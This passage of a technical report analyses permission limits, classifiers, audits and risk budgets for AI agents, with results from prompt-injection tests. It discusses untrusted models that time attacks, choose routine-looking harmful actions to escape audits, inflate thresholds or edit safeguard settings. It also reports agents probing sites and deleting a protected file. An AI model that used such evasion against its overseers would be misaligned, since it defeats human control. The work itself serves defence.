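Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Davidovich and colleagues measured losses under strict limits that partly support this, but most of those losses were avoidable. Under the strictest policy, 82 of the 89 tasks remained possible, although 32 of those required a different solution from the standard one. The seven impossible tasks can account for at most 7.9 points of any agent's loss, and the worst-affected agent lost 18.3. Agents that work better within limits should therefore lose less. The test didn't measure the hours administrators spend on configuration, which are the larger part of Anthropic's complaint.

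Advocates of enforced limits reply that a classifier can always miss a dangerous command. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that it let through 11% of dangerous commands. Willison doubts that any classifier could catch an ordinary-looking command that installs a malicious software package, and would rather run agents without access to harmful tools or data.

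Anthropic's best evidence against this worry is an outside test of prompt injection in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against its latest models without auto mode, so the classifier had very few left to stop. The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative about live checks. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer, a reduction of more than two-thirds.

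Sharma and colleagues compared auto mode with four other defences by querying each about thousands of actions, including many that the task didn't need. Leakage is the share of unneeded actions that a defence would allow, weighted by harm on the scale from 1 to 27. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the policies or made the decisions for all five defences.

| Defence | How it decides | Leakage | Fall in tasks completed (percentage points) |
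|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | A model judges each action | 0.08 | 11.3 |
| CaMeL | Rules track where data came from | 0.09 | 21.6 |
| Progent | A model writes a policy and updates it | 0.10 | 0.0 |
| AC4A | A model writes a policy once per task | 0.11 | 35.1 |
| Auto mode | A model judges each action | 0.30 | 3.4 |

These results don't clearly favour written policies over a model's judgement of each action. Auto mode, which relies on a model's judgement, left about three times as much open as any of the written policies, but Permission Assistant also relies on one and leaked no more than the policies did. Auto mode may be more permissive by design, because it tries to block dangerous actions and not every unnecessary one. The effect on completed tasks doesn't depend clearly on the type of defence either. Progent's policies didn't reduce the number of completed tasks, while AC4A's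 reduced it by more than a third, though the agents and test software differed between some rows.

A third camp holds that no fixed policy can fit an agent whose work changes as it goes. In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) point out that agents start sub-agents and take up new tools during a task, and that whether an action is appropriate can depend on its context. For example, an agent might properly enter medical details in a health app but should not include them in a message to a restaurant. Tran and colleagues don't want to rely on a model's judgement alone, because it gives no guarantee. In their design, software outside the agent sends clear-cut actions to fixed rules and ambiguous ones to a contextual check. They haven't tested the design, and they acknowledge that an attacker could manipulate the context the check relies on.

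Progent provides some evidence for this view. When Sharma and colleagues stopped it from updating its policy during a task, leakage rose from 0.10 to 0.16, while the share of necessary actions it allowed hardly changed. But a system can get most of the benefit of updating while keeping a fixed limit, because its policy can become stricter within an outer boundary that never changes.

Fixed rules are also harder to apply when the facts are uncertain. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) gives an example in which an agent is about to send out text based on two messages. A detector estimates a 0.45 chance that the first contains company secrets and a 0.25 chance that the second does. A rule that blocks any message above 0.5 would allow both. Yet the chance that at least one contains secrets is 0.59 if the two are independent,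 and could be as high as 0.70 if they are not. The paper's proposed monitor computes an upper bound on the combined risk without assuming independence, and blocks the action if that bound exceeds a fixed threshold.

This makes the rule fixed even though the facts are uncertain. The guarantee holds only if an attacker can't affect how often the detector fails, which Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume. An untrusted model that writes the text the detector reads could well affect that failure rate. The company would do better to base such rules for the maintenance agent on facts the agent can't influence, such as who owns a file or whether a person has approved a merge.

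## Calculating how much monitoring and auditing the limits save

Reviewers and classifiers don't have to examine an action that the reference monitor always refuses. Withholding a permission therefore reduces both the amount of checking needed and the damage an agent can do. Simple arithmetic can estimate both reductions, though some of the required numbers are hard to get for an untrusted model.

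### Expected loss and worst-case loss

Suppose the agent performs one kind of action f times a day. A share h of those actions is harmful, the checks miss a share m of the harmful ones, and each miss costs D. That kind of action costs f × h × m × D a day on average. The expected loss from the agent is the sum over every kind of action that the limits allow:

expected loss = Σ fᵢ × hᵢ × mᵢ × Dᵢ

Forbidding a kind of action removes its term from the sum. For example, suppose the maintenance agent can also change settings on a server that several teams share. The inputs in this table are invented, except for the 17% miss rate, which Anthropic measured for auto mode.

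| Kind of action | Times a day | Share harmful | Miss rate | Damage | Expected loss a day | Miss rate × damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work in a branch | 940 | 1 in 10,000 | 100% (no check) | £100 | £9.40 | £100 |
| Changing the shared server | 45 | 1 in 1,000 | 17% | £10,000 | £76.50 | £1,700 |
| Merging | 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 17% | £100,000 | £85.00 | £17,000 |
| Sending data outside | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 17% | £1 million | £170.00 | £170,000 |

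The expected loss is £340.90 a day. Forbidding the agent to send data outside roughly halves it, to £170.90. Leaving that permission in place and instead using a check with a 6.6% miss rate reduces the loss slightly more, to £138.10.

But the company doesn't know h for an untrusted model, which might save its misbehaviour for the most damaging moment. Against such a model, the calculation no longer uses f and h, only the largest product of miss rate and damage. In the table that is £170,000 for a single attempt. The better check reduces it to £66,000, while forbidding the agent to send data reduces it to £17,000, so the limit is now clearly the better choice. Doing both reduces it to £6,600.

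These figures assume that merged code can't leak the customer database. In the earlier reach calculation it could, because the live service can both read the database and send data out. A bad merge would then also cost £1 million, and forbidding the agent to send data would leave the worst case at £170,000. The damage figures therefore have to come from the reach calculation, because a permission's name is a poor guide to the damage it allows.

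### Spreading reviewers over fewer actions

The company's reviewers can closely examine 20 of the 1,000 daily actions, or 2%. Without limits, they can't safely skip the 940 routine actions, because a test script that looks routine could also send out customer records. If the limits prevent that, only the 45 server changes and five merges can do serious harm, and the same 20 audits cover 40% of those 50 actions.

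If a harm takes several steps, reviewers get several chances to notice it. Suppose it takes three actions and reviewers choose which actions to audit at random. Without the limits, each action has a 2% chance of being audited, so all three escape with probability 0.98³ ≈ 0.94. With the limits, each has a 40% chance, and the probability that all three escape falls to 0.6³ ≈ 0.22.

This calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful action they examine. If they examine a share a of the actions and recognise a share r of the harmful ones they examine, a harm that takes k steps escapes detection with probability (1 − ar)ᵏ. If r is 0.5, that probability is 0.97 without the limits and 0.51 with them. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and using that rate for r gives 0.99 and 0.85. Close review of a complete change should work better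 than a permission prompt, but a company that hasn't tested its reviewers shouldn't count on the figure of 0.22.

Having a classifier pick the 50 riskiest actions for review would be a less reliable substitute for limits. If the classifier overlooks 17% of harmful actions at random, a three-step harm goes undetected with probability 0.30, which is not much worse than the 0.22 with limits. But a model that has learned which harmful actions look routine can use only those, and then no audit will examine them. With limits, the 940 unexamined actions can't do serious harm, however they look.

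### A stricter check for the same number of alarms

Fewer risky actions also mean fewer false alarms. In Anthropic's March figures for auto mode, the two stages together raised a false alarm on 0.4% of actions, or four a day for an agent that takes 1,000. The first stage alone raised one on 8.5%, which would be 85 a day. But if the company checks only the 50 risky actions, an 8.5% rate gives about four a day. With about the same number of false alarms to review, it can use the stricter first stage alone, which missed 6.6% of overeager actions instead of 17%.

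The savings on audits and alarms multiply if a harmful action has to escape both the classifier and the reviewers. Without limits, 16.7% of harmful actions escape both (17% × 98%), compared with 4.0% with limits (6.6% × 60%). This is the best case, because it assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful action they examine and that the classifier's misses are independent of the reviewers'.

It also assumes that the classifier's error rates stay the same when it checks only risky actions, and they probably won't. Anthropic measured the false-alarm rates on 10,000 ordinary actions, most of which were presumably easy to recognise as harmless. Merges and server changes look more dangerous. If a quarter of the first stage's 85 alarms came from the 50 risky actions, the company would get 21 alarms a day, more than its reviewers could examine even if they did nothing else. Some evidence supports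 a rate in this range. In the deliberately vague tasks that Ji and colleagues set, auto mode blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions that reached its classifier. At that rate, the company would get 16 false alarms a day.

The miss rate can change too. Suppose half of all harmful attempts are blatant and the check misses 2% of them, while the other half are subtle and it misses 32%. Overall, it misses 17 of every 100 harmful attempts. If the limits then forbid all the blatant ones, the check's miss rate rises to 32%, although the check itself is no worse. Misses fall only from 17 to 16, because the check was already catching nearly everything the limits removed. Limits save the most when they forbid actions that a check often gets wrong, such as sending out data that the agent could disguise. Before the company switches to a stricter setting, it should measure both error rates on the actions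 that remain.

When a company uses resampling, a limit removes the same actions from every draw.

### Deciding where the audits go

Choosing audits at random gives a merge the same chance of review as a change to the shared server, even though a bad merge does ten times as much damage in the invented table. Reviewers should audit the more damaging actions more often, but they shouldn't spend every audit on them, because the other actions would then predictably go unaudited and the model could misuse them safely.

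A small example shows how to strike the balance. An agent can misuse either of two actions, one causing damage of 100 and the other 20. The company has time to audit one of them before it takes effect, and the audit prevents the damage. If it always audits the larger, the model can cause a loss of 20 with the smaller. If it tosses a coin, the model chooses the larger and causes an expected loss of 50. Let p be the chance of auditing the larger. The model can expect to cause 100(1 − p) with the larger action or 20p with the smaller. The company's best choice makes these equal:

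100(1 − p) = 20p, so p = 5/6.

The auditor should audit the larger action with probability 5/6 and the smaller with probability 1/6. The expected loss is then 16.7 whichever action the model chooses.

Suppose a limit caps the larger damage at 20, for example because each new version goes to only a fifth of customers at first. The company then does best to audit each action half the time, and the expected loss falls to 10. If the company forbids the larger action, it can always audit the smaller one, and the expected loss falls to zero.

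With n possible actions and b audits, the best expected loss is

v = (n − b) / Σ(1/Dᵢ),

provided that every Dᵢ is greater than v. An action that could do less damage than that isn't worth auditing. The formula also gives cases in which a limit is not the best purchase. With one action that can do damage of 100, four that can do 20 and a single audit, the expected loss is 19.0. Capping the largest damage at 20 reduces the loss to 16, and forbidding that action reduces it to 15. A second audit reduces it to 14.3, so here the company would gain slightly more from another reviewer.

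In *Audit Games*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) study a more general version of this problem. Their main example is a hospital that audits employees' access to patient records. The hospital commits to a probability of auditing each access, and the employee, who knows those probabilities, chooses the violation that benefits them most. The hospital's protection therefore doesn't depend on keeping its audit policy secret. A company using an AI agent should likewise assume that the agent knows the probabilities. The company needs to hide only which actions it will audit on a given day, so it should make the random draw where the agent can't see or influence it.

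The hospital also chooses a punishment x. An employee who commits a violation that the hospital audits with probability p can expect

p(Uᵃ − x) + (1 − p)Uᵘ,

where Uᵃ is the benefit from a violation that the hospital audits, before any punishment, and Uᵘ is the benefit from one it doesn't. Punishment costs the hospital something too, because a fearful workplace is less productive. Choosing the audits and the punishment together is a hard optimisation problem, since p and x multiply each other, and most of the mathematics in the paper goes into solving it approximately.

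If punishment doesn't deter, the company can set x to zero and avoid the cost of punishing. Blocki and colleagues point out that this leaves an ordinary security game, the standard model for allocating scarce inspections. This game is much easier to solve because the problem becomes linear once x is fixed. The company would still have to guess the model's goals to fill in Uᵃ and Uᵘ. The 5/6 split doesn't require this guess, because it guarantees an expected loss of at most 16.7 whatever those goals are.

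The calculation assumes that audits reduce the damage from a violation. In the hospital model, a violation that the hospital finds itself costs less than one that a journalist or regulator finds. Discovering a day later that an AI agent has leaked a customer database helps much less. Reviewers should therefore examine a merge before it goes ahead, and leave later audits for reversible damage.

Reviewers also differ in what they can examine. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources*, by Blocki, Christin and colleagues, extends the model to several auditors, some of whom lack the expertise or authority to audit certain targets. If only a few auditors can examine a group of actions, their time limits how many of those actions get audited. Suppose ten of the 50 risky actions involve database settings, and the one database specialist has time for two audits a day. At most 20% of those ten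 get audited, however many generalists the company employs. Forbidding some of the ten would leave the specialist with fewer to cover.

### Letting agents take extra access and auditing it later

In *Managing Information Access in Data-Rich Enterprises with Escalation and Incentives*, Zhao and Johnson (2010) propose giving employees more freedom than a fixed limit does and relying on audits to prevent abuse. Employees start with a basic level of access and take more when they need it, without waiting for approval. The firm later audits these escalations and penalises anyone who abused them. Zhao and Johnson use a game-theoretic model to show that such a policy can prevent employees from having either too much access or too little.

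*A Longer Leash*, from the Tuck School of Business, cites a 2008 study of a large investment bank in which 50% to 90% of employees had more access than they should. It also quotes Johnson calling least access "broken everywhere". If the firm's limits are that loose in practice, auditing a few deliberate escalations may well protect it better than relying on those limits.

But the scheme depends on penalties. Suppose an employee can gain £1,000 by abusing an escalation and keeps the money even if caught. If the firm audits 2% of escalations, the penalty must be as bad for the employee as losing more than £50,000 to deter them. If it audits 40%, the threshold falls to £2,500. Limits that leave fewer actions to audit let the firm check a larger share of them, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter a human. Neither penalty would deter an agent that doesn't care about being penalised.

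Audits can still stop an agent from repeating a harm. If the company audits each harmful action with probability p and withdraws the agent's permissions the first time an audit catches one, the agent commits 1/p harmful actions on average, including the one caught. That is 50 at an audit rate of 2% and 2.5 at 40%. The company also has to withdraw those permissions from other agents that run the same model, since they may behave the same way.

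Even 2.5 leaks of a customer database would be too many. Johnson and Zhao advise against using escalation for a firm's most sensitive information. For an agent, the exception has to also cover anything the company couldn't tolerate happening several times. Escalation might suit a maintenance agent that occasionally needs to restart a test server, but it wouldn't suit access to customer records.

### Limits on totals

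An agent can also do serious harm through many small actions that the company would allow individually. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to restart a service. A planted log entry could make it restart the service repeatedly, so that customers can never use it. No single restart breaks a rule, so the company needs a limit on the total number of restarts.

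The idea goes back to *Horizontal Integration* (listed in the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports*), a December 2004 report by JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government. The Pentagon had asked the group to review the system for classifying secrets. According to The Washington Times (2004), JASON found that military personnel often bypassed the unwieldy system out of frustration, and that nobody could adjust the balance between security and operational needs. JASON proposed measuring the risk of each transaction instead of labelling each document by the damage its disclosure could do. For example, showing someone a document once on a secure screen is less risky than giving them a paper copy.

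*Trading in Risk* (Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi, 2007) describes JASON's plan as three steps. The organisation measures risk, sets a maximum for each document, and then limits the total expected damage by issuing a fixed number of risk tokens. Each access uses up some of the requester's tokens. One token might represent the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance read one document on a screen for a day. *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2007) points out that JASON gave no mathematical method for working out how many tokens other kinds of access should require.

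Cheng and colleagues define risk as the probability of damage multiplied by its value. Their system allows any access whose risk is below a "soft boundary" and refuses any above a "hard boundary". Between the two, it can allow an access and deduct the amount by which the risk exceeds the soft boundary from the user's risk budget. Accesses below the soft boundary don't count against the budget, so the organisation's total risk can exceed the sum of these budgets, although the paper says it always stays below it. With a soft boundary of 1, an agent could make 1,000 accesses with a risk of 0.9 each, for a total risk of 900, without using any of its budget. People rarely work fast enough for this to matter much, but an agent can do it in a day. The company should therefore count every access against an untrusted model's budget.

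A fixed supply of tokens limits how much access people can get. Molloy and colleagues argue that it also limits the damage even if the risk estimates are wrong, but if a database query uses a tenth of the tokens it should, the true damage could be ten times the budget. A model that chooses when to misbehave would choose the action whose risk was most underestimated. A risk budget also makes it hard to say what a user can't do, since most requests are allowed until the tokens run out. The company still needs to prohibit outright any action it could never accept.

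RATION applies the idea to AI agents. Du and colleagues argue that it suits them better than it suited people, because agents act at machine speed and real-world consequences don't deter them. Before a task starts, a language model reads the user's request and extracts any explicit constraints, such as the permitted recipient of an email, a maximum of £200 per transfer or a total of three messages. It also assigns the task to a category, such as scheduling or payments. Each category has a list of allowed tools and thresholds for three quantities:

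- the number of tool calls
- the number of calls that change data or contact a third party
- the number of text tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) that the agent has used

The thresholds come from earlier harmless runs in the same category. By default, each is set at the 95th percentile, so about one ordinary run in 20 will exceed it. With three quantities, between 5% and 15% of ordinary tasks will trigger at least one intervention, if new tasks resemble the old ones.

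During the task, an ordinary program tracks the totals. It blocks any call that breaks an explicit constraint or uses a tool that isn't on the list. If a call would exceed one of the three thresholds, the program holds it, prompts the agent to reconsider, and then raises the threshold by half. The agent can propose the same call again. A threshold of 20 calls becomes 30, then 45, and passes 150 after five interventions. Such a threshold slows a persistent model but never stops it, so unlike the explicit constraints, it isn't a permission limit.

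Du and colleagues tested RATION against prompt injection on four benchmarks, using GPT-5.4 on DTap and the older GPT-4.1 on the other three. They chose these models partly so that attacks would succeed often enough to measure. Each cell shows the result without a defence, then with RATION.

| Benchmark | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
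| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

The protection interfered little with ordinary work. It was weakest on DTap, the hardest benchmark, where results varied widely by field. The attack success rate fell from 40.6% to 4.0% in customer service, but only from 48.5% to 39.4% in medicine, possibly because much of the medical work ends in a written diagnosis or treatment plan, and RATION checks tool calls, not the truth of what an agent writes.

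Most of the improvement came from fixed rules. On AgentDyn, explicit constraints on single actions reduced the attack success rate from 53.7% to 22.4%, and explicit totals reduced it to 9.1%. The tool list brought it to 5.9% and the three thresholds to 1.4%, though the thresholds also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%. In DTap's telecoms tasks, the thresholds did not reduce successful attacks. On both sets of tasks, it made little difference to security whether the thresholds were set at the 80th percentile or at the highest recorded value. The most important totals were those in the user's request.

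RATION also helped when nobody was attacking. In 12 tasks, the web page an agent needed was missing. An undefended agent did something unsafe in ten of them, such as probing other parts of the site without permission, while an agent with RATION did nothing unsafe in any of them. The test was small, but it covered overeagerness, which defences against injection often don't address.

A company that doesn't trust the model would have to change the design. In the main tests, as in Progent's, the agent's own model helped write the limits, so a trusted model or a person would have to do that instead. An untrusted model could also inflate the thresholds by making more tool calls than it needs in its early, harmless runs, so the thresholds should come from runs by trusted agents.

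The totals also leave out the calls that RATION blocks or holds, which matters when a live check follows the limit. Suppose the company allows five merges a day and the check misses 17% of harmful ones. If the cap counts only merges that go ahead, a model can keep submitting harmful merges until one passes, and it has a 98% chance of getting one through within 20 attempts. If the cap counts attempts, the model gets only five tries, and the chance falls to 61%, or to 29% with a check that misses 6.6%. These figures assume that the check's misses are independent, and they are still uncomfortably high. Stopping the agent after its first refused merge would reduce them to the miss rate for a single harmful attempt, or slightly above if the agent can make more harmful merges once one has passed.

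### When one fault disables both layers

A forbidden action may still go ahead, because the reference monitor can fail. Suppose the monitor fails to block 1% of attempts to send data outside, and a check behind it misses 17% of those. Then 0.17% of attempts succeed, and the expected loss from one attempt at a £1 million leak is £1,700.

The multiplication is correct only if the check works as well when the limit has failed as it does at other times. But the two may depend on the same settings file, which the agent has found a way to edit. Or they may both rely on a description that wrongly lists a tool as read-only. Suppose a shared fault of this kind causes half of the limit's failures and always disables the check. Both layers then fail in

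0.5% + (0.5% × 17%) = 0.585%

of attempts, more than three times the product, and the expected loss is £5,850.

Improving the check hardly helps in that case. Reducing its miss rate from 17% to 6.6% lowers the combined failure rate only from 0.585% to 0.533%, while removing the shared fault instead lowers it to 0.085%. Spending money on separate settings and machines for the two layers can therefore reduce failures more than spending it on a better classifier.

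Two layers can also fail together because the same cases are hard for both. Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands but only 5.2% of those that auto mode had let through. If the failures had been independent, 9.5% of the commands would have escaped both layers, instead of 10.4%. The difference is small only because the testers caught so few dangerous commands. If reviewers normally catch 90% of harmful actions but only half of those the classifier misses, multiplying the two layers' miss rates would understate the combined miss rate by a factor of five.

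A company that hasn't tested its layers together can't tell how much their failures overlap. The safe assumption is that they fail together as often as the more reliable one fails alone. Here that means 1% of attempts, or £10,000, which is still less than the £17,000 worst case for a merge in the table of invented figures. Even on that assumption, the company should improve its check on merges before adding another layer behind the ban on sending data.

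## Testing what the limits add

A company can measure what its limits add by attacking its own agent with the limits on and again with them off, then comparing how often the attacks succeed. It also has to give the agent ordinary tasks both times and check whether it completes them, because a monitor that refuses every call would pass a mathematical proof of security, as Dongol (2026) points out in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*.

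### Describing what the agent can do

A result applies only to the permissions the agent had during the test, so the testers need to write them down. For the maintenance agent, the description might look like this:

| What to describe | Maintenance agent |
|---|---|
| Tools | Reads the code and writes to a branch, but also sees descriptions of the merge and database tools |
| Credentials | Has its own access token; the test server that runs its code has no database password |
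| Network access | Can reach its model and the company's store of software libraries |
| Other agents | Can influence the release agent, which reads its branches |
| Time | Works for one day, takes up to 1,000 actions and leaves no notes for the next day |
| Knowledge of the safeguards | Sees each refusal and the reason for it, but not the log or the monitor's code |

Evaluations of control protocols fix a set of permissions like this one, so their results hold only for that set.

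An agent can be shown tools that it isn't permitted to use. When Alhindi tested limits enforced by the seL4 kernel, the model's prompt listed every function in every version of the test, including functions the kernel would block. If the limited agent had been given a shorter list, its prompt would have changed along with its permissions, and the test could not have shown which change stopped the attacks.

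Other agents can affect a model's vulnerability to attack as much as tools do. In *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing teams of agents, attacks on the model Qwen3-235B succeeded 17% of the time when it worked alone and 36% when it worked in a team arranged around a central agent.

The length of the test matters because some safeguards keep records for only one session. Muruaga's monitor forbids certain pairs of actions within a session but allows the same pairs when they are split across two sessions. Its test results therefore don't apply to an agent that can carry data from one session to another.

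It is easy to overlook what the attacker can observe. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves the exact text of a reply, and her approval allows one message. An instruction hidden in an email tells the agent to send her private data instead. The monitor refuses that message unless the private data are identical to the approved reply. Either way, the attacker receives the same reply, so the safeguard is secure against an attacker who sees only the messages. But if the data and the reply are identical, the reply goes out one step earlier, and an attacker who can also time the messages learns that they match.

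Dongol's proofs don't cover a model that reacts to the monitor's refusals. An untrusted model might well react to them, so tests should show its stand-in every refusal the real agent would see.

The testers should also try each forbidden action themselves before they start, because the agent's real permissions may be wider than described. While Jing was testing an agent without its sandbox, two commands reached the live system and deleted a protected file.

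### Three stand-ins for a misbehaving agent

Testers can't count on an agent to misbehave when they need it to, so they use a stand-in:

- **A model fed hostile text.** The testers plant an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email, and see whether it obeys.
- **A model with attack actions inserted.** The model works on an ordinary task, and the test software adds the attacker's tool call to the model's own.
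- **A script in full control.** A program takes the model's place and makes every call the attack needs.

When a test uses hostile text, an attack has to get past both the model and the limits. If the model obeys a share r of the planted instructions and the limits let through a share s of the attacks it then attempts, the attack success rate is r × s. A low rate may mean that the limits are good, or only that the model is hard to fool. Tests that use inserted actions or scripts don't depend on whether the model obeys, so r is in effect 1 and the result measures the limits.

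Kodathala tested aiAuthZ, a policy engine on a separate machine, using the banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the data an agent reads. The test ran 20 pairs of a task and an attack on each of two 2026 models, Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash. No attack succeeded against either model, even without a defence. Adding aiAuthZ therefore prevented no attacks and reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%, so on these figures the company would be better off without it.

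The test provides almost no information about s, so that conclusion would be wrong for an untrusted model. The models did make seven calls that served the attacker, including two password changes. The policy engine blocked all seven, and the attack success rate doesn't include them.

The effect on ordinary tasks is uncertain too. Kodathala traces the 20-point fall to one blocked payment to a new payee, which suggests there were only about five ordinary tasks. Fable 5's score also fell to 80% with spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text but doesn't block payments.

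A model's resistance in one test is also a poor guide to its resistance elsewhere. Kodathala hid an instruction to leak data in the middle of a harmless log and varied the log's length. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused the instruction at 500 tokens but followed it at 4,000, 16,000 and 48,000. Gemini 3 Flash followed it only at 4,000. Muruaga cites a larger test with 272,000 attacks, in which all 13 frontier models complied at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

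Shi and colleagues ran AgentDojo with several models, which makes it possible to see how much the choice of model affects the apparent benefit of their system, Progent:

| Agent's model | Attack success without Progent | With Progent | Fall in percentage points | Share of successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% | 38.9 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% | 6.3 | 93% |
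| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 | 94% |

Progent cut the attack success rate by more than eight times as many percentage points for GPT-4o as for Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injection, but it removed nearly the same share of successful attacks for both. That share is the better measure of a limit's effect, although it is undefined when no attacks succeed without the limit, as in Kodathala's test.

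The system automatically approved every policy expansion, so the 1.0% for GPT-4o also isn't the result of a fixed limit. With the first policy fixed for the whole run, the rate was 2.5%.

### What the main tests found

| Test | Stand-in | Attack success, limits off → on | Cost to ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alhindi | Model fed hostile text | 48% → 7% | Tasks completed fell from 68% to 58% |
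| Alhindi | Script in full control | 99.6% → 27% | No figure |
| Muruaga, data theft | Inserted actions | 75–100% → 0% | 8.6 or 13.9 points fewer tasks completed |
| Muruaga, manipulation | Inserted actions | 90.5% → 12.1% | As above |
| Jing | Harmful commands sent straight to the policy gate | 98.3% → 7.7% | 11.1% of ordinary tasks refused |

**seL4.** Alhindi used 249 attack cases from AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks. GPT-4o mini ran each case three times with hostile text, giving 747 runs for each version of the test. To measure the effect of the move to seL4 alone, one version ran the agent there with permission to use every function. Attacks succeeded in 48% of those runs, compared with 52% on an ordinary computer, so the move made little difference and the fall to 7% came from the limits.

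Even so, comparing the totals slightly overstates the effect of the limits. Successful attacks fell by 306, from 358 to 52. Alhindi followed up the 358 attacks that had succeeded without limits and found that, with limits in place, the kernel refused a call the attack needed in 233 of them. Another 35 succeeded again, using only functions that the task required. The other 90 failed without any such refusal, for example because the model happened to ignore the instruction that time. The remaining 17 successes with limits were attacks that had failed without them.

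Without limits, the script succeeded in 248 of the 249 cases. With limits, the kernel blocked 181 of those, or 73%. The other 67 still succeeded, which is 27% of all cases and about four times the rate with hostile text. The limits were the same in both tests, but the script always makes every call an attack needs, which a fooled model doesn't always do. A company that doesn't trust its model should plan for the 27% rate rather than the lower one.

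Both figures are also close to a best case, because Alhindi gave the agent exactly the functions in the benchmark's own solution to each task. A company rarely has the solution in advance, and Noyan's classifier made mistakes in both directions when it worked from task descriptions.

Alhindi reports that the share of tasks completed fell from 68% to 58%, a drop that was not statistically significant (p = 0.267). But with only 37 tasks, the test could easily have missed a real drop of that size.

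**Bounded Agents.** Muruaga tested 609 task-attack pairs from all four of AgentDojo's areas. The software inserted the attacker's call just after the model's first legitimate one. Some attacks failed even without a defence, because AgentDojo checks the final outcome and the inserted call sometimes came before the agent had the data the attack was meant to steal.

With the limits on, no data theft succeeded, and attacks that destroyed something fell from 38.6% to 4.0%. Of the 18 attacks that got through, four were deletions, which succeeded because the list of forbidden pairs didn't include reading and then deleting. The other 14 used a kind of action that the user's task also needed, mostly creating calendar entries. Muruaga writes that neither kind is a core limitation. This is fair for the deletions, which another rule would stop, but no rule about kinds of action can separate a false calendar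 entry from a genuine one.

The gap is wider on InjecAgent, another benchmark. Muruaga's rules blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, which took at least two steps, but let through 60.4% of 510 attacks that did direct harm, because those needed only one permitted action.

The limits reduced task completion more when nobody was available to approve actions. Over 949 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions.

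Inserting one call at a fixed moment is a simple attack. Muruaga acknowledges that it doesn't wait for a better opportunity or try another route after a refusal. Alhindi's script makes all the calls an attack needs, but it too follows a plan written in advance. A capable model might find a route that neither researcher thought of.

**Jing** tested 117 harmful commands, each written to get past the rules. A simple gate that matched text in commands reduced their success rate from 98.3% to 43.6%. The full set of checks reduced it to 30.8%, and adding the sandbox reduced it to 7.7% (nine commands), though Jing used a simulated sandbox for that last step.

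Jing then had an agent run 94 of the commands in the real sandbox. The agent itself refused five, so those didn't test the sandbox, and 23 others couldn't run, had no effect or gave an unclear result. Of the remaining 66, five took effect, or 7.6%. The simulation had also predicted that five of the 94 would take effect, but the matching count was a coincidence, because it had predicted five different commands. One reason was that the simulation assumed that a sandbox that blocks writing to a place would also block deleting there. A company that uses a simulation should therefore compare its predictions with real runs case by case.

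The simulation was wrong about ordinary work as well. It refused 11 of 54 ordinary tasks, but five of those only read files, which the real sandbox allows. The other six refusals are the 11.1% of tasks shown in the table.

### What counts as a success

The score has to depend on what the agent changed or disclosed, not on what it tried to do. Shi and colleagues found that AgentDojo counted one of its attacks as successful whenever the attacker's call appeared in the record, even if Progent had blocked it. They corrected those results by hand. Testers should still record blocked attempts separately, since the seven blocked calls in Kodathala's study were the only sign that the limit had anything to block.

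A disclosure isn't always a loss either. Suppose an assistant sends its user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. If a hidden instruction makes it send the calendar, the attacker learns only what an ordinary request would have revealed. Dongol therefore compares each agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor but never obeys hidden instructions, and counts only leaks that the reference agent doesn't produce. Sending a password reset code along with the calendar would count as a leak.

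The number of blocked actions is a poor measure of how much a limit interferes with harmless work, for a similar reason. In *ORBIT*, a monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks, but the agents tried again and completed about as many tasks as before. This is visible because *ORBIT* pairs every attack condition with a harmless one.

### Testing limits and monitoring together

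*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that nobody says how much protection each layer of defence adds, even though everyone recommends using layers. Part of the reason is that many tests add layers one at a time. Jing's sandbox, for example, is tested only on top of all the other checks. The benchmark has no version with the sandbox alone, so it can't show whether the sandbox and the policy gate fail on the same commands.

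To find that out, a company needs four versions of the test, or arms. In this invented case, each arm faces 200 attacks by a script in full control:

| | Monitoring off | Monitoring on |
|---|---|---|
| **Limits off** | 120 succeed (60%) | 36 succeed (18%) |
| **Limits on** | 30 succeed (15%) | ? |

The limits alone let through 30 of the 120 attacks that would otherwise succeed, or 25%. Monitoring alone lets through 36 of the 120, or 30%. If the two layers fail independently, the attack success rate with both should be

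60% × 0.25 × 0.30 = 4.5%,

which is nine successes in 200.

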